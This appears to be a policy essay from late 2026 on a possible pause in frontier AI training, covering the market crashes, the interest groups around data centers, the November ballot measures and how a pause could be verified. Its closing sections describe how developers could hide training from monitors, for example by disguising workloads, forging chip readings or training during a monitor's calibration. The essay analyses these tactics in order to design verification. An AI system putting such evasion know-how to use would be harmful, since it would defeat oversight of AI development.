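Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4%, Intel's 6% and SoftBank's 11% on Monday, September 14, 2026, the first trading day after the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown.

SoftBank's fall is hard to interpret because Sam Altman had also said that OpenAI would not go public that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment" to do so, according to the Los Angeles Times. SoftBank's investors may have cared more about the longer wait for a market price on its OpenAI stake than about a pause.

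Nvidia's fall was small, but investors may have doubted that a pause would happen. Nobody knows how much the calls raised their estimate of its likelihood. If their estimate rose from 5% to 15%, a 3% fall implies that a pause certain to happen would cut Nvidia's value by 30%. If their estimate rose by 30 percentage points, the implied cut is 10%.

### The November crash

The second fall was much larger. On Thursday, November 5, two days after Democrats won heavily in the midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.6% in its worst day in 19 months. International Business Times' *Five Forces Behind Wall Street's $3 Trillion Tech Crash* reports that the main index of American-listed chip companies dropped 12%. South Korea halted trading the next day.

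Shares in the neoclouds IREN, Applied Digital and Nebius each fell more than 14%, while among the hyperscalers Amazon fell about 2.5% and Alphabet and Microsoft about 2%. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* adds that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record.

Reports of the total loss range from just over $2 trillion to about $3 trillion, mostly because they count different companies at different times. The Korea Times gave the lower figure before the market closed, counting only the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on one exchange. International Business Times gave the higher one after the close, for the S&P 500. Many companies belong to both indexes, so adding the figures would count their losses twice. MacCarthy and Klaus also use the $3 trillion figure, but for the November crash in general. Measuring from October's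 peak or including foreign shares would give a different total.

All of these are falls in the value of shares, which are much less dangerous to the financial system than losses on loans. This is because shareholders who lose money usually don't owe anyone anything, while a bank or fund that borrowed to lend must repay its own creditors even if its loans aren't repaid.

Shares partly recovered. The S&P 500 fell more than 11% below its October record but was within 5.3% of it by December 1, according to HeadTopics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery*. Nvidia lost nearly half its value and was still down about 34%. It fell another 3% the next day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

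The price of CoreWeave's debt hit its low about three weeks after the crash. Its bonds due in 2032 had sold for face value in June. They fell to 71.75 cents on the dollar in late November and recovered to 79.25 cents by December 3, according to UDN's *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本*, a Taiwanese report. The cost of insuring its debt fell by more than two percentage points that week but was still more than twice its June level.

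Strong demand for the $4.35 billion loan let CoreWeave cut the interest rate it first offered by a quarter of a percentage point. So the chain of events stopped short of lenders refusing all new funding. But lenders were mostly betting that Meta would pay its bills, so the loan doesn't show that they would fund a neocloud whose main customer was a developer under a pause.

### What caused it?

Many investors blamed the election for the losses. Several winning candidates had campaigned against rapid data center construction, and the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the US capacity due to open in 2028. The pattern of losses fits this explanation well, because companies that build data centers and supply their power equipment fell much further than companies with large businesses elsewhere.

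But limits on construction should make existing data centers more valuable, because customers would have fewer alternatives. CoreWeave probably fell anyway because so much of its value depends on sites that aren't running yet. In September, it had contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power but was using only about 1.7.

Weak company forecasts explain less. The chip designer Qualcomm disappointed investors late on November 4, and one portfolio manager thought this mattered more than politics. But the weakness was in its phone business, and its forecast for data center chips was better than analysts had expected, so the news gave investors little reason to sell neoclouds.

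U.S. interest rates had risen in late summer, and the Bank of England raised its own rate on the day of the crash. Higher rates hurt neoclouds most because they borrow most. Each extra percentage point on CoreWeave's $47 billion of debt would cost it about $470 million a year once it had refinanced all of it. But higher rates alone are a poor explanation for such a large one-day fall.

MacCarthy and Klaus blame a growing belief, which predates the election, that AI revenue won't justify the investment. They cite Gartner (2026), which reported on October 14 that data centers need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 but can expect at most $3.6 trillion. Gartner based the $8.5 trillion on about $7 trillion of spending and a 12% return. Hong (2026) took the title *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* from this gap.

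Gartner concludes that by the end of 2030 more than $3.5 trillion of this spending could be at risk of impairment, meaning companies might have to record their data centers as worth less than they paid. Neoclouds would suffer first, and Gartner predicts that over 80% of them will stop operating independently by 2030. Stronger companies might buy some of them and take on their debts.

The estimate is useful but easy to overinterpret. Data centers that open in 2029 or 2030 will earn most of their revenue later, and Gartner itself thinks the industry might reach a 12% return at the end of 2032. Companies can also cancel spending they have only announced.

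The fall in CoreWeave's bonds supports MacCarthy and Klaus's view that these doubts matter. Protos reports that the bonds were yielding 15% by October 13, a day before Gartner published its estimate and three weeks before the election. The 2032 bonds had fallen to 75 cents on the dollar by October 14, so about 25 of the 28 cents they lost between June and late November were lost before the election. Traders probably already doubted that CoreWeave could repay its debt, though they may instead have expected the election result.

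Share prices are better evidence that the election played a part. Chip and data center companies began to fall the day after it, even as the main indexes rose. Doubts about revenue had probably left investors ready to sell, and the election results gave them a reason to do it at once. Later in November, the scandal at Nvidia and worries about circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customers, drove prices down further. Nvidia, for example, is one of CoreWeave's largest investors and also sells it chips.

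Investors mainly feared that companies would build fewer data centers, not that training would halt. Building fewer data centers would reduce the supply of compute and tend to push rents up, while a halt to research would reduce demand and push rents down. A neocloud with its chips already running might benefit from a construction ban but go bankrupt in a research halt, so November's losses can't be used to estimate what a pause would cost.

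### Would a crash prevent a pause or replace one?

A government that feared a credit crisis would have a strong reason to avoid a pause, particularly when CoreWeave's bonds already traded at distressed prices. The timing of a pause would matter a lot. In August, CoreWeave said rents for the newest chips were setting records, and a neocloud that lost a tenant could probably have found another quickly. By late November, losing a tenant would have been much harder to survive.

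A crash could also slow AI development without any law. If lenders refused to fund new data centers, the stock of chips would grow more slowly and developers would have less money for training. MacCarthy and Klaus expect slower construction to make training more expensive and push developers towards inference. Their prediction is plausible if compute supply falls behind demand. But in a crash caused by weak demand, compute would get cheaper, and a developer with cash could afford a larger training run.

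Bankruptcy wouldn't remove the existing chips either. A failed neocloud's lenders would want rent, and they would probably sell the data centers to a stronger company or keep them running under new management. Google or Meta might end up with more compute at a lower price. If deliveries stayed level, the world's stock of compute would grow 1.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.5-fold on its recent trend. A crash would therefore slow the growth of frontier training at some companies and perhaps speed it up at others, without anyone checking what they trained.

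A pause might reduce the losses that Gartner predicts. Suppose it led companies to cancel half of the $6 trillion they plan to spend from 2027 to 2030. Total spending would fall from $7 trillion to $4 trillion, and if the revenue needed fell in proportion, it would drop from $8.5 trillion to about $4.9 trillion. If AI revenue stayed at $3.6 trillion, the shortfall would shrink from $4.9 trillion to $1.3 trillion. If weaker models cut revenue by a third, to $2.4 trillion, the shortfall would still be only $2.5 trillion. The companies that had planned to build would be better off, but a neocloud that had already borrowed would benefit little, because it would owe just as much and its customers might be poorer.

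## Who would oppose a slowdown because of the data centers, and who would support it?

Chipmakers, AI developers and national governments have the strongest reasons to resist a halt to frontier training. Landlords, utilities and towns that tax data centers mainly need the chips to stay in use, so they could probably accept a halt that still allowed inference. Construction unions depend more on new sites being built than on existing ones staying busy. Support could come from American voters, who chose to limit data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026. But those votes were about construction, and a pause in training would do little to reduce the electricity bills and noise that many voters complained about.

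### Why owners organize

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Everyone in the large group benefits from a victory whether or not they helped win it, so most people leave the work to others.

Renting the five leading developers' research compute for a year would cost about $72 billion, or roughly $14 billion per developer. If a one-year pause were worth $300 to each of 340 million Americans, the total benefit would be $102 billion, but no individual would have a reason to spend more than $300 campaigning for it. A company that expects to lose $14 billion could justify spending $100 million to prevent the pause, since that is less than 1% of the loss.

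Owners of fixed assets have an extra reason to fight new rules, because they can't get their money back. A company that hasn't built a data center yet can invest in something else. The political scientists Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale made a similar argument about climate policy in 2021. They described it as a contest between owners of assets that cause warming, such as oil fields and coal plants, and owners of assets that warming threatens, such as coastal property. Each side fights harder as its assets come closer to losing their value.

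Data center owners should be easier to satisfy than coal plant owners. A data center that stops training can still earn money by serving customers, while a coal plant can't earn money without burning coal. Chips also last several years, compared with decades for a power plant, so data center owners have less future income to defend.

Two other differences from climate policy make a pause harder to win. An oil field's owner can sell next year the oil left in the ground this year, but a data center's owner permanently loses the revenue from unused computing time. Also, a loss of control over AI doesn't threaten a particular group's property the way rising seas threaten beach houses, so a campaign for a pause has no obvious group of property owners to fund it.

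### Nvidia and the chipmakers

Nvidia earned $89 billion of its $96.2 billion revenue from data centers in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). In a pause, Nvidia stands to lose growth, not the money from chips it has already sold. Business Standard's *After 11 days as interim CEO* reports that in November Nvidia raised its forecast for next year's revenue growth from 70% to about 75%.

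Halting research at the five leading developers would free less than a quarter of the world's AI compute. If Nvidia's sales next year were a quarter below its forecast, its revenue would still grow by 31%. But customers might also cancel orders if they stopped expecting better models, so Nvidia depends on frontier training even though most of its chips are used for other work.

Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as CEO on November 12 after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him, and the board reinstated him on November 23. NPR's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026) says the board consulted senior government officials first. President Trump called Huang's leadership necessary for the success of "not only the Company, but the American Economy". In September, Huang had dismissed AI doomsday scenarios as totally unfounded, according to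 the Los Angeles Times.

Most of what is publicly known about Nvidia's lobbying concerns export controls, the rules that limit which chips it can sell to China. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that the company spent $90,000 on lobbying in 2022 and nearly $5 million in 2025, while its number of lobbyists grew from four to 34. Nvidia's general counsel also helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association. A former official of the association said Nvidia overruled even statements that recognized the government's national security concerns.

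Nvidia spent $2.2 million on US lobbying from July to September 2026, a company record, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Its sales bring in that much about every three minutes. Nvidia has also set up a political action committee, to which each employee can give up to $5,000 a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Washington Influence With New PAC As AI Regulations Loom* (2026).

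Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026), a Brazilian report on the three companies' record US lobbying spending, warns that the sums don't show whether the lobbying worked or which side a company took on a particular bill. Nvidia has a record of fighting rules that shrink its market, so it would presumably fight a freeze on chip deliveries much harder than a training halt that left orders intact.

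### Power companies, landlords and lenders

A utility sells the same electricity whether a chip is training a model or answering a user, so it would lose little from a halt to training. But after an order to switch the chips off, a utility that had built power lines and plants for a large site might try to recover the cost from its other customers, and some households could face higher bills. Companies that make turbines and transformers depend instead on new sites being built.

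The landlord of a running data center needs a paying tenant but may gain from limits on construction. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a legal analysis of the November votes, says operating sites already seem to be gaining value. Developers of new sites have the opposite interest, and many companies both lease out running sites and develop new ones.

So far, companies have organized mostly to protect the construction of new data centers. Cawley (2026) reports that OpenAI, Blackstone and SoftBank have formed a lobbying group, the American Infrastructure Alliance, which will first try to stop states from blocking AI data centers.

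Among lenders, those whose borrowers rent data centers to AI developers would be most at risk during a training halt. Lenders who hope to finance new sites also have a stake in construction. Common Dreams' *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'* reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, accepted nearly $150,000 from people with AI and data center investments, including executives at Blackstone.

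The industry's usual public argument is about jobs and taxes. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed their construction ban, the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, replied that American data centers had supported 4.7 million jobs and generated $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023, according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. These are the industry's own figures and cover every kind of data center. They also predate the sale of most of today's AI chips, so they are of almost no use for estimating what a pause in frontier training would cost.

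### Builders and their unions

Construction unions have become some of the industry's most useful allies because their members can defend a project both as neighbors and as the people who will build it. AP's *In the PR battle for AI data centers* (2026) reports that, by union officials' estimates, data centers provide at least 40% of members' working hours at the building trades council in Columbus, Ohio, and at least half at an electricians' local in the Washington area. In southwestern Pennsylvania, a boilermakers' local that had taken no apprentices for four years now has a class of more than 200.

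Contractors also depend on data center work. Among Associated Builders and Contractors members with more than $100 million in yearly revenue, 42% have data center contracts, according to EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation* (2026).

Some unions have made support for data centers a condition of their political backing. Townhall's *Even Unions Are Recognizing That AI Data Centers Are America's Future* (2026), an opinion piece that draws on the Wall Street Journal, says a steamfitters' local covering Virginia, Maryland and Washington told candidates who oppose new data centers not to expect its endorsement. A Kansas union endorsed a Republican for governor mainly because the Democrat opposed data centers. New York's governor has ordered a halt to permits for some very large AI data centers until July 2027. Aracich (2026), president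 of Long Island's building trades council, argued against the order in *Debate data centers on facts, not moratoriums*.

Unions whose members do other work see it differently. WEMU's *Huron Valley Area Labor Federation calls for data center moratorium* (2026) reports on a Michigan federation of more than 22,000 workers. Its president said most of them gain nothing from the construction but "sure as hell pay the cost".

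Builders have little direct interest in how the chips are used. A ban on construction would end their data center work, but they would lose jobs from a training halt only if it led companies to cancel sites.

### Town halls and national capitals

Data centers bring in property tax, which local governments can often collect whether the machines are training models or serving customers. A long shutdown might eventually reduce a site's value and therefore the tax on it. Some places collect less than they seem to because they offered tax breaks to attract the data center.

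Local officials must also face voters who dislike the buildings. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, approved an outright ban on data centers and recalled the mayor and two council members. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* attributes the recall to the officials' support for bans. That is hard to reconcile with the vote for a ban and may be an error for support for data centers.

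National governments have the most direct interest in frontier training. In September, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and saying the United States was ahead of China. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar argument against regulation. Keeping data centers busy serving customers wouldn't satisfy a government that thinks this way, because a rival could use the time to train a better model. But the installed chips could make a joint pause easier to accept, since each government could resume training if the other cheated.

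### The AI industry's political money

Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, campaigned on AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wants light national regulation. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules. Supporting regulation is very different from supporting a pause, though some AI executives have also called for a slowdown.

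Public First, which wanted more AI regulation, outspent Leading the Future in the midterms, by more than $63 million to at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. AI developers disagree about which rules would be good for them, although Olson's theory predicts that an industry with so much invested would act together.

| Network | Congressional candidates backed | Elected, by early count |
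|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | 17 | 10 |

These results are poor evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The networks' most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost. Brockman then withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI's employees protested.

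The networks then mostly avoided close contests. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analyzed federal filings in late October and found that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. One late exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, where the Republican lost despite more than $4 million in support from Leading the Future. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that the side crypto and AI groups backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Much of that money came from cryptocurrency companies, including $64 million in Ohio, so the total is weak evidence about AI.

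Elon Musk spent far more than all of this, putting more than $445 million into the election, mostly to help Republicans. His company SpaceX owns some of the largest AI data centers, but he has so many other interests that nobody could say how much of the money had to do with the data centers.

Technology companies and their allies also lost the local votes almost everywhere, despite outspending their opponents. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, claims that they outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 nationwide, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), though the true ratio may have been far lower. Concentrated interests usually do best on issues that few voters follow, and by November many voters were following this one.

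Even if the AI industry loses most public arguments, it could block a pause for years by keeping the support of 41 senators. A new law needs a House majority, normally 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed to the 60-vote requirement after the election.

### What voters decided in November

Voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on November 3 and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them. National Law Review says officials have counted the votes on all 41. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC for the same total and Bloomberg for the single exception, Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to add a review for industrial projects.

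Other trackers count slightly different sets of measures, but the overall result is the same. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a firm that counted 44 successful restrictions. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) reports a Ballotpedia tally for the whole year, in which 46 of 47 decided measures favored limits.

Not all of the 40 communities rejected data centers outright. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) describes a wide range of measures. Several Ohio towns banned all data centers, while others banned only those above 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin community will require a public vote on projects that cost more than $450 million, and some Illinois votes were only advisory. Other measures were moratoriums, some as short as 180 days. One of the stricter measures, in Kansas, is a ten-year ban on data centers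 that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

A 25-megawatt cap would exclude any site close to the size of New Carlisle, which has about 40 times as much power, but would still allow a small data center for inference. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest projects face delays. Towns worried about their power grids may therefore have made training sites harder to build than inference sites, probably without intending to.

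The effect on construction is uncertain. Tom's Hardware says that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. EC&M quotes a tracking group that counted 75 projects blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. That count includes delays from any kind of local opposition, which may explain much of the gap. MacCarthy and Klaus cite an estimate that 41% of planned capacity is in states backing a construction pause, so the delays could grow. However, state laws often protect projects that already have approval.

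### Opposition to buildings and support for a pause

Several winning candidates campaigned against data centers. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called his opponent "the face of data centers". Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has called for an immediate moratorium. James Talarico, who won the Texas Senate race, wants conditions instead. According to Tom's Guide's *Here's what James Talarico, Abdul El-Sayed and other US midterm election winners* (2026), he would make data centers pay for the grid improvements they need, reduce their water use and let communities decide whether to accept them.

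Because both Texans won, the results don't show which policy voters preferred. Democrats also did well almost everywhere, partly because of the economy and healthcare, so data centers may have decided few of these races.

The Michigan Senate race best shows how opposing data centers differs from supporting a pause in frontier AI. Rogers, the Republican, supported a one-year moratorium on AI data centers in the state. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, also wanted to halt construction, but only he called for a pause in the development of advanced AI. He did so in a September video, as Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026) reports, and again in October. His pause would last until the government had set up an agency able to inspect AI developers and block dangerous models. White and FOX 2 Detroit both report that El-Sayed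 won.

Some members of Congress would support a slowdown. The day after the 2026 midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes the backlash against data centers to concerns such as electricity bills and noise, as well as to AI itself. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but many of them want regulation or cheaper electricity and have not asked for a pause.

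Opinion polls show the same difference. In a Pew survey that FOX 2 Detroit cites, six in ten adults said they would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area. The NBC exit poll is more relevant to a pause because it was about AI's effect on society rather than on neighborhoods, and two thirds of voters said AI would do more harm than good. But those voters might prefer safety tests, taxes or job protections over a halt in training.

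### Could both sides accept busy data centers?

A government could try to divide the opposition by halting frontier training while letting companies use their chips to serve customers. The next table compares each group's losses under that policy with its losses under limits on construction alone.

| Group | Halt to training, inference allowed | Limit on new construction |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Some future sales | Much of their growth |
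| Utilities | Little | Future customers |
| Power-equipment makers | Orders for canceled sites | Many new orders |
| Owners of running sites | Some rent | Nothing, and rents may rise |
| Builders and their unions | Work on canceled sites | Most of their data center work |
| Lenders | Payments from weak borrowers | New business |
| Local governments | Little | Future tax revenue |
| National governments | Their lead, unless rivals also stop | Faster growth in compute |
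| AI developers | Their next models | Cheaper and more plentiful compute |

If data center construction continued during a training halt, every group except chipmakers, developers and national governments would probably resist the halt only moderately. Unions would keep most of their work, and utilities would keep their customers. But the stock of chips would go on growing, and people who voted against data centers would see more of them built.

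Adding a limit on construction would reduce the overhang and appeal to those voters. It would also partly protect owners of running sites, because the shortage of new data centers would help offset the lost demand from research. But the unions and Nvidia would then have much more to lose, and Democrats would have to choose between some of their oldest allies and a large majority of local voters.

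Governments sometimes pay owners to accept policies that hurt them. Germany agreed to pay two companies €4.35 billion to close their lignite coal plants early. If research chips were moved to serving customers, chip owners as a group would lose between $38 billion and $130 billion a year, based on the earlier estimates of how rents would respond and assuming owners rented out all their compute. The government could pay much less by compensating only landlords and lenders at risk of bankruptcy, but even that would be hard to defend to voters who had just chosen to restrict the industry.

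Payments would not satisfy a national government that feared losing its lead. It would want good evidence that its rivals' data centers had also stopped training and were serving customers instead.

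## Do large data centers make a pause easier to verify?

Large data centers are easy to find, and inspectors could count the chips inside them. But it is hard to tell from a building's size whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. In recent experiments, researchers distinguished the two on small numbers of chips with 97% to 98% accuracy. Nobody has yet shown that this works across a large site whose owner is trying to hide something.

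To check a pause, a government has to find the data centers, count the chips in them and establish what the chips are doing.

| Method | Finding sites | Counting chips | Establishing use | In use today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Good above about 10 megawatts | Rough, from cooling equipment | No help | Yes, in researchers' public databases |
| Electricity data | Shows large, steady loads | Rough | Promising in simulations | Yes, for researchers' estimates |
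| Sales and factory records | Names owners, often not locations | Best for totals | No help | Yes, for estimates and export controls |
| Inspections | Can check suspected sites | Exact | Good with full access | No, because no pause agreement exists |
| Readings from the chips | No help with hidden chips | Can confirm declared chips | Good if nobody can forge them | Owners can read them, but secure reporting is still in development |
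| Sensors outside the chips | No help | No help | Good in small experiments | Only in experiments |

### Finding the sites

The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has 1,037 megawatts of power for its computing hardware. A site this large needs so many chillers, power lines and backup generators that they are easy to see in satellite images, and construction takes long enough for analysts to photograph it many times.

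*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents. The New Carlisle data center is about 100 times that size.

Cooling equipment is the main clue that a building houses a large data center. A data center with 10,000 H100 equivalents can fit in a building of 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building stands out. A data center with 1,000 H100 equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

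The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open study of a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

Electricity records have a similar limit, because aluminum smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, most of which presumably do work other than frontier AI. An investigator also needs the utility's cooperation, and a site with its own gas plant might not appear in the utility's records.

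These limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be hard to hide 100,000 H100 equivalents in one place, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

### Counting the chips

New chips are the easiest to count because few companies can make them. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new chip and track it to a declared data center.

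Chips already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million H100 equivalents and could match 15.7 million to a particular owner. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A cluster that size would be larger than New Carlisle, which has about 700,000, but the missing chips probably belong to many different owners.

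Once inspectors can enter a site, they can check the chips' serial numbers against a list like the one MIRI's draft agreement requires. Without access, analysts have to estimate the number of chips from the site's power and cooling.

In 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a "Compute Pause Button" that combines such records with controls on the hardware. Chips would contain tamper-proof limits on how much computation they can do or which other chips they can connect to. A global registry would track chips and their buyers. Governments would also control chip exports and limit production. Al Ramiah and colleagues say the system would fail if any of these measures were missing.

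Al Ramiah and colleagues also compare the system to income tax. The law defines what is taxable, employers withhold tax before workers receive their wages, and auditors later look for evasion. A government running a pause would similarly set a limit on training, block unlicensed chips in advance and audit records of chip use afterwards. They acknowledge that some of these tools aren't ready, particularly the changes to hardware.

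Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s could reach in a little over three days at 35% utilization. An expert panel would lower the ceiling whenever tests showed that a new model had matched an older one's performance with less compute.

### Training or inference?

From outside, a data center looks the same whether it is training a model or serving customers, and the owner can switch between the two by changing the software.

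From October 2023 to January 2025, the US government required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). A reporting rule relies on developers to be honest, and researchers have been looking for ways to check their reports.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is an early verification proposal. As Belfield describes one part of it, an auditor would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing. Koopmanschap and Barten also credit Shavit with the idea of re-running declared work to check that it gives the result the developer reported.

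Numerical precision doesn't reliably distinguish training from inference. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers, so training doesn't always need more precise numbers than inference. A more promising sign is that training repeatedly changes the numbers that make up a model, while inference doesn't. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could develop a way to monitor those changes in under three years.

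A mathematical proof that a chip did only what its owner declared would be more reliable, but it is slow to produce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, cites a method that took 803 seconds to do this for a single inference by a fairly small model.

Physical measurements are much faster. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and built a program that identified training with 98.2% accuracy. But the program detected only about 43% of the hardest type of disguised training when it had been built without examples of that disguise.

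It also wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. At a site with 700,000 chips all serving customers, that would mean about 21,000 false flags per check. Inspectors could reduce the number by looking for groups of flagged chips, since a large training run has to use many chips at once.

A bigger problem is that the owner's software supplies the readings. A dishonest owner could invent them or replay old ones, so the method needs tamper-proof hardware that ordinary data centers don't yet have.

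In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Using five seconds of measurements, their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training stands out mainly because the chip briefly draws less power each time it updates the model.

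They then tried four ways of disguising training. The program detected three of them at least 99% of the time without having seen them before. It detected the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, and an extra rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a developer hiding a run might need up to three times as many chips to finish it on schedule.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what the owner's declared work looks like and flags everything else, instead of learning what training looks like. On one H200 running a very small model, it caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

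One false alarm every 8.8 hours is excellent for a single chip, but the same rate across 100,000 chips would mean about 11,000 false alarms an hour. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, so an inspector still has to find out whether it was training. The monitor needs recordings, made over several days, of every kind of work the owner declares. When it used a simpler set of recordings from a single day, it flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

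The recordings are also the weakest point, because the operator controls the chip while inspectors make them. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may learn to treat training as normal and never raise an alarm. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and test the monitor regularly with known examples of training.

Measuring a whole building's power use would avoid putting a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, describes a method for detecting training from the regular rhythm that its repeated steps produce in a site's power use. In simulations, the method detected training hidden among inference, but real data centers may be messier than simulated ones. The same researchers' *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much hidden computation a given power record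 could allow. Kimpson reports that the upper limit is much lower if inspectors can re-run the declared work.

Even a perfect detector of training would miss a developer that was using a model to write data and storing it for a later training run, because producing that data is inference. So inspectors would still have to check who the customers for inference are.

### Less time to catch a cheat

Inspectors also have to work faster as the stock of chips grows. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Gan models a joint pause in which a follower six months behind the leader may secretly resume development. In the model, the follower closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader, and the rest of its progress comes from its own research.

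Because compute doubles every six months, the follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheats after one year, and 5.7 months if it cheats after two.

Cheating doesn't pay if the follower is likely enough to be caught while the leader can still respond. In Gan's example, inspectors must be able to detect cheating at a monthly rate of at least:

0.383 ÷ months the follower needs to catch up

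The 0.383 measures how tempting it is to cheat, based on values Gan chose for illustration. The formula gives a rate of about 3.2% a month at the start of the pause and 6.7% after two years. In both cases the follower has a 32% chance of being caught in time, but after two years the inspectors have less than half as long to catch it.

In Gan's main example, the rising cost of monitoring ends the agreement after 18.9 months. That limit would fall to 10.9 months if the leader needed two months to restart its own program, or if compute doubled every three months instead of six.

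A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that weighs the pros and cons of cheating as Gan assumes. But a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of going undetected. To cut that to 10%, inspectors would need a monthly detection rate six times as high.

### Hiding 1 percent

The follower in Gan's scenario secretly restarts its whole program, but a country might instead declare nearly all its chips and hide a few. The next table compares hiding 1% of the world's chips at the end of 2025 with hiding 1% after the stock has grown tenfold, which would take about two and a half years at the recent rate. It assumes the hidden chips can work together on one run, with the same speed and utilization as in the earlier calculations.

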